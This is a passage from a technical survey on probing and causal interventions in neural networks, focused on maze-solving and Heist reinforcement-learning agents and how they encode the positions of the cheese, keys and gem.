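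Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare a representation with a simpler version of itself, such as one that keeps only the identity of each word. By this test, the language model BERT provided more information about parts of speech than the control did in only five of eleven languages. Belinkov cites later work that found this approach almost equivalent to control tasks, which use random labels, and notes that control tasks are hard to extend beyond facts about single words. They are also hard to apply to facts about a whole board, such as whether a Sokoban level is still solvable, because it isn't obvious what the random labels should be assigned to.

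A control can also test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis still beat this control. For an agent, the time step could play the same role as position, since it is usually easier to guess late in an episode whether the agent will reach the cheese.

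### Layers and checkpoints

If a fact becomes easier to decode from one layer to the next, or during training, this suggests that the network has learned to compute it. In one of Zhang's world models, the ball's position scored 0.83 in the component that compresses the image and at best 0.85 in the ten layers after it, so nearly all of the computation that made the position decodable happened in the first component. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports its Sokoban probes layer by layer and repeats them at checkpoints during training. It uses new data for each checkpoint because the labels depend on the agent's behavior, which changes as it learns.

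Differences between layers can have other causes, however. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of the language model ELMo with a linear probe. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because each word's identity was harder to decode from it. Training would seem to add almost nothing if accuracy were the only measure, since an untrained network reached 96.3%, but that network's selectivity was only 20.6.

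A network can also encode a fact that doesn't matter to its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to predict the property from these models. The equivalent for a maze agent would be to train it with rewards unrelated to the cheese and then probe for the cheese.

Belinkov concludes that probes make networks somewhat less opaque and can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Absolute claims about a representation's quality are harder to defend. Probes also find only properties that someone thought to look for, and interventions are needed to test whether the network uses them.

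### The Atari study

Anand and colleagues included several of these baselines in their study of image encoders for 22 Atari games. On data from random play, always giving the most common answer had a mean F1 of 0.14, an untrained convolutional network reached 0.44, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 0.82. The untrained network scored 0.58 for displays such as the score and clock, but only 0.19 for small objects such as balls. The directly trained network scored 0.66 for small objects.

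In an appendix, they probed the features of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. These agents had the same encoder design, and all the probes in this comparison used frames from the agents' own play.

| Game | Agent's mean game score | Most common answer | Untrained network | PPO agent | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
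| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The PPO features scored below the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games. The two tied in Asteroids, and the PPO features scored higher only in Tennis, a game the agent lost on average.

The Pong result is especially odd because 21 is a perfect score, and an agent that wins every point almost certainly responds to the ball. The way the probes were scored may explain part of the result. The probes were linear, read only the final 256 features, and had to choose among 256 possible values, so a position that was off by one counted as wrong. To play well, an agent may need only a rough idea of whether the ball is above or below its paddle. The result therefore shows that exact coordinates were hard to read linearly from those features, not that the agent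 had no information about the ball.

Anand and colleagues call the finding preliminary and ask for tests on other policies and models. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) later probed agents trained with PPO and another algorithm, SAC, on sliding-tile puzzles. Agents with higher probe accuracy tended to learn faster, with a correlation of −0.81 between probe accuracy and the number of steps needed to reach 80% success. This makes it less plausible that agents trained by reward generally do without accurate state information, but the study compared agents with one another on a different task and did not retest the Atari result.

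### A confounded label

None of these baselines helps much if the label is ambiguous. Suppose the cheese is always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 block of our 16-by-16 maze. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs the center of the block is never more than two squares off on either axis, and its average error is 1.2 squares per axis. If the researcher counts predictions within two squares on each axis as correct, the probe's accuracy is 100%.

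Test mazes with the cheese moved to random squares can distinguish a probe that reads the cheese's position from a constant guess. The probe would keep its accuracy, but the average error of the constant guess rises to about 5.9 squares per axis. Only 25 of the 256 possible squares, or about 10%, are within two squares of the guess on both axes.

The constant guess would have had an $R^2$ of 0, so we could have detected it without moving the cheese. But suppose the mazes vary in size and the cheese is always in the top-right corner. The cheese's coordinates then vary from maze to maze, and a probe that reads only the position of the outer walls will have a near-perfect $R^2$ on held-out mazes of the same kind. We can detect this by moving the cheese, because the probe will still predict the corner.

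The single-square cheese probes described earlier may have a similar weakness. If half of the mazes contained no cheese, as the description suggests, a probe that responded to cheese anywhere would score as well as one that responded only to cheese at the chosen square. Testing the probes on mazes with cheese elsewhere would distinguish the two.

When a probe trained on mazes with the cheese in the corner fails on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent may still encode the new position. The probe was never trained to decode positions outside the corner. The remedy is to train a new probe on mazes with the cheese in varied positions, keeping the agent frozen, and test it on other mazes. This still assumes that the activations mean the same thing in both settings, and in at least one maze agent, a channel changes meaning out of distribution.

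### What a failed probe can mean

Belinkov notes that researchers often take a low probe score to mean that the property is absent or unusable, but the probe may have been in the wrong place. In the maze agent from *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition*, a probe on the convolution inside one residual block had an F1 of 0 for the cheese, while a probe on the block's output scored 100%. A residual block adds the result of its convolutions to its own input, so the cheese's position can bypass the convolutions. The F1 was 81.20% at the action output but only 2.73% at the value output, which is a single number and can hardly identify one square.

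The code may also be nonlinear, as it seems to be for the grid maps in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* demonstrates this most clearly. It passed the state of a simulated cart and pole through a fixed function that mixes the numbers but can be reversed exactly, so no information was lost. Linear probes then did poorly, while nonlinear ones had an $R^2$ of 1.

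The probe may also have failed because it had too little data. Researchers can check this by refitting it on growing portions of the data. If the score is still rising when all the data is used, the failure is weak evidence that the layer lacks the fact. Researchers can also test the same kind of probe on a comparable fact that the layer probably contains, such as the mouse's own position.

Sometimes a probe fails because the fact is absent from the activations. When the world models in the cart-and-pole task received one image at a time, which shows no motion, the probes on two of them had velocity errors about 130% as large as the shuffled-target control's. The errors fell to 1–2% when the true velocities were added to the input, so the probes could read velocity when it was available.

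For a policy, it also matters whether the network could have encoded the fact. Allchin found that a transformer trained directly on whether the count of 1s was odd or even performed at chance (0.54) on sequences longer than those in training. If a probe failed on a reward-trained transformer for such sequences, training on reward might not be the cause. In the case of the missed coin, "the agent did not detect it" is the most likely explanation only if the network could have encoded the coin, and if capable probes with enough data fail to find the coin at every layer but succeed on a comparable object.

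## How can one test whether the agent uses what a probe reads?

A network can encode a fact that has no effect on what it does. A three-unit toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, adapts easily to the maze. Let $c$ be the cheese's column, $g$ the column of the top-right corner, and $y$ the column the mouse heads for:

$$h=(c,\;0,\;g),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=g$$

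A probe on $h_1$ decodes the cheese's column perfectly, but $h_1$ has zero weight in the output, so the mouse runs to the corner regardless of where the cheese is. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, then $c=g$, and reward could not have favored a network that uses $h_1$ over this one.

Trained networks do encode information they don't use. In the constant-property experiments that Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) probed for tense in language networks trained only on past-tense sentences. The probes reached up to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from word representations learned beforehand, since it fell to 61–63% when the networks started from random ones. In a synthetic version, the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter at random into half of the strings, and probes detected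 it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded the letter less strongly but did the task equally well. Game agents usually start from random weights, so the 61–63% result and the synthetic one are more relevant to them. These results suggest that some incidental encoding is likely, especially in large networks.

If the fact is visible, the first test is to change the observation. If moving the cheese changes the action probabilities, the agent uses something about the cheese. Researchers have to edit the activations to find out which ones carry the information, or to test a fact that isn't visible, such as a plan.

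### Adding the probe's direction

Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weights for the cheese's column, scaled to length 1. The edit is

$$h'=h+\alpha\hat w$$

A positive $\alpha$ raises the column the probe predicts. If the agent seeks the cheese and uses this direction, it should move right more often for positive $\alpha$ and left more often for negative $\alpha$. Random directions of the same length serve as the control, because a large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's output.

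Zhang applied this edit to one of the Atari world models. The size of the change in the model's predictions correlated with $|\alpha|$ at 0.96 or above, and Zhang concluded that the model uses the decoded facts. This is weak evidence because Zhang reports no results for random directions, and the measure doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

Allchin ran a stricter test on agents with a hidden task state, checking whether each edit changed the most probable action to the correct one for the new state. In seven agents trained with an extra loss for predicting the state, this happened in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random directions of the same length. In five agents with a planning gap, meaning that they performed poorly even though the state was decodable, it happened in 4–47% of cases, compared with 4–7% for random directions. The edits did better than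 random directions in three of these five agents, so a planning gap doesn't prove that an agent makes no use of the state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also uses interventions to check that a Sokoban agent's decoded plans affect its moves.

### Projecting the direction out

A removal edit subtracts whatever the activations contain along the probe's direction:

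$$h'=h-(\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

After a researcher removes the probe's directions from the agent's activations, the probe gives the same answer for every input. If the agent uses the fact that the probe decodes, behavior that depends on that fact should get worse, and by more than when the researcher removes the same number of random directions. Hilton and colleagues, for instance, edited a CoinRun agent to blind it to certain hazards. Setting the value along a direction to zero may not remove a coordinate, such as the cheese's column, because later layers might treat zero as cheese in some particular column.

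In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the method on the language model BERT. They fitted a linear probe, projected out its directions, fitted another probe to the remainder, and repeated this until probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the study with two methods that remove less information. Mean projection, for example, removes only one direction per class, based on the class averages. BERT's accuracy without any edit was about 94%.

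| Removed property | Method | Study | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase starts | Repeated probes | Elazar and colleagues | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | Repeated probes | Elazar and colleagues | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relations | Repeated probes | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
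| Grammatical relations | Mean projection | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relations | LEACE | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Phrase starts are a clear example of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. A probe identified them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removing the property.

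Grammatical relations seem to matter, but much less than the first study suggested. In the replication, removing 779 random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones, so the collapse in accuracy was not evidence that the model used the targeted directions. The two methods that removed fewer directions lowered accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, while their random controls had almost no effect.

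Removing a property from the activations can also remove information that correlates with it. Both studies checked for this by giving the network the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its output stage, to see whether performance recovered. In a maze agent, if the researcher fits the probe on mazes where the cheese is always near the corner, projecting out the cheese's position may also remove information about the corner's position.

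Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of error with separate validation probes. For an edit meant to give the fact a new value, they define

$$C=1-\delta(\hat P_Z,P_Z^*),\qquad S=1-\frac{\delta(\hat P_{Z'},P_{Z'})}{m},\qquad R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

Completeness $C$ compares the validation probe's output for the target fact $Z$ after the edit with the intended output. The output for another fact $Z'$ should stay the same, and selectivity $S$ compares it before and after the edit. The distance $\delta$ ranges from 0 to 1, $m$ is its largest possible value in that case, and $R$ is the overall reliability.

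When a fact has a value in every state, as a mouse's position in a maze does, it is probably better to set a new value than to remove the old one. In BERT's last layer, the best method for switching a subject between singular and plural had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Removing the same information with the same classifiers had a completeness of 0.33 and a reliability of 0.46. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal is ill-defined here, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Some mazes have no cheese, so a researcher who removes the cheese from an agent's activations can compare the result with activations from those mazes.

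*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on two other language models. But completeness only measures what another probe can decode after the edit, so researchers still have to check the model's behavior.

### Setting one grid position

In a convolutional layer, a researcher can edit a single activation by hand. If channel $k$ is active where the cheese is, the edit sets its value at row $i$ and column $j$ to a high number:

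$$h'_{k,i,j}=a$$

If the agent uses a channel that tracks the cheese, editing that channel to indicate a different square should make the agent head for that square, and this should work for many squares. The same edit can be made in a channel that does not track the cheese for comparison. Placing real cheese on the chosen square shows how large an effect to expect.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected a maze agent by setting one activation in a channel to 5.5. They tuned this value by hand on one maze, so evidence that the agent uses the channel has to come from other mazes. Researchers should also report the channel's usual range, since a value of 5.5 might affect the agent's behavior even if ordinary values don't.

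### Activation resampling

Resampling avoids having to choose a value. The researcher runs the network on a second observation $x'$ and copies a chosen set of activations $A$ into the run on the original observation $x$:

$$h'_A(x)=h_A(x')$$

Ideally, $x'$ is the same maze with only the cheese moved. If the agent uses the cheese's position in these activations to choose its action, it should behave as though the cheese were in the new place. For comparison, the researcher copies activations from a different maze with the cheese in its original place, which should not change the action. If the action does change, the activations also carry other information that affects it.

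Mini and colleagues made this comparison for eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese, at squares where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Copying the channels' activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position. Even moving the real cheese often leaves the best action unchanged, so we should not expect the 40% figure to approach 100%.

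### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can create activations that no real observation would produce. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius $r$. Replacing one of them with its value from another observation can move the point as far as $r\sqrt2$ from the center. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and shows that several common methods shift activations in real language models away from their usual distribution.

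Such a shift is harmless if the later layers cancel it, but otherwise it can activate a normally inactive part of the network. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes and added the difference between the class averages to inputs from one class. For one of the two inputs, the decision flipped only because a unit that was inactive on every natural input became active. They also show that an edit may look harmless in one context and change the output in another, which is a reason to test edits in many mazes.

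The toy maze network shows how far this can mislead. Instead of copying whole units, a researcher can copy only the part of the activations that lies along a unit vector $v$:

$$h'=h(x)+\big(v\cdot h(x')-v\cdot h(x)\big)\,v$$

Let $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and suppose the cheese and the corner are both in column 16 in the first maze, while in the second the cheese is in column 4. The activations are $(16,0,16)$ in the first maze and $(4,0,16)$ in the second, so the edit produces $(10,-6,16)$. The output is then $2\cdot(-6)+16=4$, and the mouse heads for the new cheese column, although the unedited agent never uses the cheese's position. The activations differ between the mazes only in the first unit, but the edit also changes the second unit, which is always zero in normal runs, and this change alters the output.

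An automated search might pick this vector, even though nobody would choose it by accident. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction along which replacing the activations' component changes the output in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues used it on the language model GPT-2, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Copying only the component along a direction in one layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but copying the layer's entire activations slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the next weights cancel, the effect fell to 14%, whereas a direction in the network's main pathway kept nearly all of its effect. In our maze network, removing the canceled part reduces the effect to zero.

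Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They calculate that in the original toy network, where one input drives both the first and third units, the check also rejects the direction that really carries the signal. In their example, the output should change from 1 to 5 but reaches only 1.8, because the remaining direction is left at its shortened length. At full length the output reaches 5, but it also reaches 5 for the misleading direction, so the check cannot distinguish the two in that network. The check works in the maze version because the cheese moves and the corner does not.

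Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak because the edit in the disputed layer flipped at most 4.2% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a component can matter even if editing it alone doesn't flip the answer.

Later work by Liu and Chen (2026), *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, better tests how often edits succeed through hidden pathways. They added such pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. The distance between edited and normal activations was not a reliable way to identify those edits. On one task, edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal than the others.

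Liu and Chen had more success with a test on the later layers. They kept each unit in those layers within its range from normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This identified most of the misleading edits when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. DAS was especially prone to producing misleading edits. On one task, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these pushed individual units out of range.

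In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task when the researchers barred DAS from using the genuine direction. These rates come from language models and may not hold for game agents, but the mechanism requires only weights and activations, so the same precautions apply. They are easier to take in a maze because the simulator can supply pairs of observations that differ in one fact, and the networks are small enough to check every later unit.

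### When an edit fails although the agent uses the fact

The network may hold a second copy of the information. Suppose two units both encode the cheese's column and a later unit takes the larger value. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but setting both to zero removes the column.

Mini and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in their maze agent. Even editing all eleven channels redirected the agent less effectively than moving the real cheese, so they concluded that the network has other circuits for tracking the cheese. Makelov and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where backup components become active after researchers disable the usual ones. Researchers should therefore edit the activations everywhere a probe can decode the fact, first separately and then together.

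The edit may also come too late in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case removing that information later would have no effect. Projection also leaves nonlinear information intact, so an edit may have no effect because it removed only part of the information.

Agents are harder to edit because they act over many time steps. An agent without memory receives the cheese's position again with every image, so the researcher has to repeat the edit at every step. If the agent has memory, editing the image features may leave an older copy of the position in the recurrent state.

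Finally, an edit may have no visible effect because the chosen situation leads to the same action either way. If the cheese and the corner are both to the right, the agent will go right whether or not it uses the cheese's position. Researchers should test at junctions where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, and record the action probabilities, since an edit can shift these without changing the most probable action. They should also try the same kind of edit on a fact the agent certainly uses, such as the position of a nearby wall. If that edit has no effect either, the method has probably failed.

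## Do maze agents encode where the cheese, keys and gem are?

Langosco and colleagues trained the best-studied maze agents on Procgen mazes with the cheese in or near the top-right corner. For one agent, the cheese was always on the corner square. For others, it was on a random free square in the top-right 2-by-2 block, the 3-by-3 block, and so on. At test time, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. Each agent receives an image of the whole maze at every step and has no memory.

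The agent trained with the cheese always in the corner square ignored cheese elsewhere and ran to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese placed within larger regions reached it more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Mini and colleagues focused on the 5-by-5 agent, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others to the corner, and occasionally to neither. They ran it on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

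The mazes have no loops, so cheese off the route to the corner lies on a side branch, which an agent that did not detect the cheese would have little reason to enter. The agent must therefore detect the cheese in many of these mazes. This does not explain why it passes the cheese by in the other 28.6%.

Three distances predict the choice fairly well: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The larger each distance, the less likely the agent is to go to the cheese. A logistic regression on all three was right in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese. The distance to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered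 it by less than one percentage point.

Mini and colleagues also conclude that visual closeness attracts the mouse, because the straight-line distance to the cheese had an effect even after they accounted for the number of steps. The evidence for this is weaker, because when they repeated the regression on 13 agents from the series, with about 550 mazes each, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three agents and slightly positive in one. The coefficients for the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

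If the agent seeks cheese less often when the cheese is farther away, it may register distant cheese poorly or be less attracted to it. The activations can help distinguish these two explanations.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the positive activations in 11 of these channels moved with it. The best known is channel 55, which is positive at the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the mouse's pull toward the cheese and seemed to change nothing else.

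They picked the channels by eye, so the resampling test described earlier is more important evidence. Moving the cheese in the copied maze raised the share of changed actions from 11% to 40%. A second resampling test added eleven other channels, chosen at random, as a control. It averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
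|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But these channels also had a larger effect than the others when the cheese stayed in the same place, which is surprising if they carry only its position. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts and suggest that they may have picked channels that have a large effect on the action in general.

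The hand edit described earlier gives a more direct demonstration. It raises one activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, and often sends the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how well this works for a target $t$ steps from the start, Mini and colleagues computed

$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at each square $s_i$ of the shortest path. They removed the cheese and tried every square of 13-by-13 mazes as a target. The average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are averages per step and not success rates. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete ten in a row only about 1% of the time, although a mouse that strays can still turn back.

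Placing real cheese on the target square worked even better, which Mini and colleagues interpret as evidence of the other cheese-tracking circuits mentioned earlier. The gap could also arise because raising a single activation per channel poorly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

They also tried removing the cheese from the activations. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese when the mouse is at its starting square, and subtracted this same vector at every later step. Over 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square. The mouse often behaved exactly as if the maze contained no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's behavior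 incoherent, so the cheese vector seems to be a fairly specific code for cheese at a certain place.

Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. This is mild evidence against the idea that the agent passes the cheese because its internal cheese signal is too weak, since strengthening the signal should then have made it go for the cheese more often.

The edits to individual channels also suggest that the cheese's position can be present halfway through the network without determining where the mouse goes. A false cheese signal, much like real cheese, attracts the mouse most reliably near the route to the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in the eleven channels from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The conclusion is the same whether one regards channel 55 as a belief about the cheese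 or as part of a motive to seek it. A researcher could test it directly by measuring how accurately the channels mark the cheese in mazes where the mouse does not go to it.

The mouse's attraction to the corner seems partly separate from its attraction to the cheese. Turner, who supervised the study, compared the activations for a maze with those for the same maze after opening a path to a higher top-right square. Adding the difference, called the corner vector, drew the mouse toward the corner, and doing this while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner has no explanation for that.

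### From the cheese's position to a direction

In July 2023, another researcher searched the last convolutional layer of the same agent for the source of the wrong turns. The study began with two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Across this pair and its rotated versions, the activations in the layer's channel 121 summed to more than 35 when the path led up and less than 11 otherwise.

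In random mazes with the cheese in the training region, a sum above 30 almost always meant that the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the sum was a much less reliable sign of this. At decision squares where the sum was above 30, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but going up usually took it toward the corner and away from the cheese.

Channel 73 plays the same role for "right". The figures below are for decision squares where its sum was above 30.

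| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese was right | 98% | 33% |
| The way to the corner was right | 2% | 67% |
| The mouse went right | 98% | 98% |

The mouse followed the signal equally often in both sets of mazes, but the signal no longer matched the way to the cheese when the cheese could be anywhere. Part of this change may come from the mazes rather than the channel. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so when the cheese can be anywhere, a step up or right is more likely to lead to the corner than to the cheese. Decision squares are also closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the study did not control for this.

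The researcher then tested whether channel 121 affects behavior, using 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. Setting the channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The edit helped in 15.7% of mazes and hurt in 3.5%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upward, but it is weaker evidence that the channel is responsible for the misgeneralized goal. The mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, so any edit that weakened its tendency to go up would probably help.

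An early layer can hold the cheese's position correctly even when a later signal of direction is wrong, because the direction takes much more computation to find. Cheese has a distinctive color, so a few filters can mark it anywhere in the image, including places where it never appeared in training. To find the first step toward it, the network has to combine the cheese's position with the mouse's position and the layout of the walls between them. This takes many layers because each convolution passes information only a short distance. In channel 55's layer, cheese in the top-left corner of the image can affect only part of each channel's grid.

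The network also had little to gain in training from doing this computation for every possible cheese position. When the cheese is in the top-right 5-by-5 block of a 25-by-25 maze, the routes to the cheese and to the corner are usually the same for most of the way, so a network that computes the route to the corner will take the right step almost everywhere. It needs the cheese's exact position only near the end, when the cheese is close to both the mouse and the corner. This would explain why the agent still goes for cheese close to the corner and the decision square, and often passes by cheese far from them.

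A confounded label can also mislead a researcher who probes the later layers. The labels "the cheese is up" and "the corner is up" mostly agree in the training mazes, so channel 121 looks like a reliable signal of the way to the cheese when it is tested only on those mazes.

### Do other maze agents do the same?

The September 2023 post *High-level interpretability* describes linear probes for the cheese's position on three networks of the same design: the 15-by-15 agent, which reaches the cheese fairly consistently; the agent trained with the cheese always on the corner square; and an untrained network. The researchers used about 1,500 mazes with the cheese in varied positions. In the middle and later layers, per-square probes scored higher on the 15-by-15 agent than on the other two networks.

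So the cheese's position is harder to decode from the activations of an agent that ignores the cheese. This is the closest the maze experiments come to showing a perception gap, but they compare only one network of each kind. The probes beat the 0.5 baseline even on the untrained network, so the corner agent's activations probably still contain some information about the cheese, though training gave the agent no reason to use that information.

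A second experiment added a red gem to the mazes as a control. From the later layers of the 15-by-15 agent, probes could decode the positions of the cheese and the mouse, but they decoded the gem's position only about as well as from an untrained network. The gem was harder to decode than the cheese even from the input image, but the mouse seemed harder still, and probes could easily decode it from the later layers. This suggests that the network retains the positions needed for its task and not those of every object in view.

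*High-level interpretability* also points out two limits of probe scores. They can't distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it. They also can't show which agent is heading for the top-right corner, because all the networks encoded that corner's position.

Turner repeated the cheese-vector edit on other agents from the series and judged the results by eye. The edit reduced cheese-seeking in all the agents that clearly go out of their way for cheese. The result was ambiguous for the 2-by-2 agent, which rarely does, and the corner agent had no cheese-seeking to reduce. This is the closest available replication of the main finding. It suggests that the other agents also use the cheese's position at this layer, but not that they have channels like channel 55. A replication on newly trained agents would add more evidence, since these networks all come from the same series.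 The cheese was also easy to decode from early layers of the maze agent in the bilinear-network study, but those probes covered only one square.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of the agents from the series with different methods. They saw no channel in the first convolutional layer that was active specifically at the cheese or the mouse. In the next layer they examined, some channels were active specifically at the mouse but none at the cheese, and they suggested that goal misgeneralization or the layer's lower resolution might be the reason. But when they grouped positions in the first layer by their activations across all 64 channels, the cheese and the mouse each stood out from the walls and paths, so the first layer distinguishes the cheese through a combination of channels. Their grouping methods gave unclear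 results in the layer that contains channel 55, and they left most of that layer uninterpreted.

They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that contribute most to the agent's output. In one maze, the area around the cheese was highly salient while the mouse moved in the opposite direction. This is consistent with the agent detecting the cheese but not seeking it in that maze. In another maze, the mouse was already in the top-right corner with a straight path left to the cheese, but the probability of moving left was below 10% and the cheese was hardly salient. These results are only suggestive, because each observation comes from a single maze and there was no baseline.

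### Keys and a gem

Maze has a single object to find. Heist, the Procgen game with keys and locks, has up to four: a blue, a green and a red key, which the agent must collect in that order, and then a gem. For a recent master's thesis, a researcher trained a smaller agent with 5 convolutional layers on Heist for about 800 million steps. Once the agent had mastered the game, the researcher trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent had to collect next and which direction it should move in.

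| Decoded fact | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

Layers labeled "conv" are convolutional, and the later "fc" layers are fully connected. The thesis interprets the scores as showing that the network first identifies its target and then computes how to reach it. The decline in next-object accuracy after conv3a fits this account. The rise in direction accuracy is weaker evidence, because accuracy was already 63.6% at conv3a and was less than four points higher at the best later layer.

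The 99.3% figure is little evidence that the agent encodes where the keys and gem are. Because the objects are collected in a fixed order, a probe can predict the next one from which keys are still in the image, without any information about their positions. The keys also differ in color, so a probe on the raw image would be a useful baseline.

The scores for conv1a and fc3, at the two ends of the network, may also understate what those layers encode. Some single channels in conv1a identified particular objects with over 90% accuracy, so the whole layer's 20.0% is probably due to a poorly fitted probe, unless the single-channel task was much easier. The thesis attributes the chance-level scores in fc3 to compression into the final outputs. But if fc3 supplies the action probabilities of an agent this competent, a good probe should be able to read the direction there.

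To find out how the network distinguishes its targets, the researcher placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of a T-shaped maze and recorded the activations along the same route. The same channels were active for all four objects, but their average activation depended on the object. Along the route, a channel's averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in conv3a. Some of this similarity is expected, because the four images differed only in one small object.

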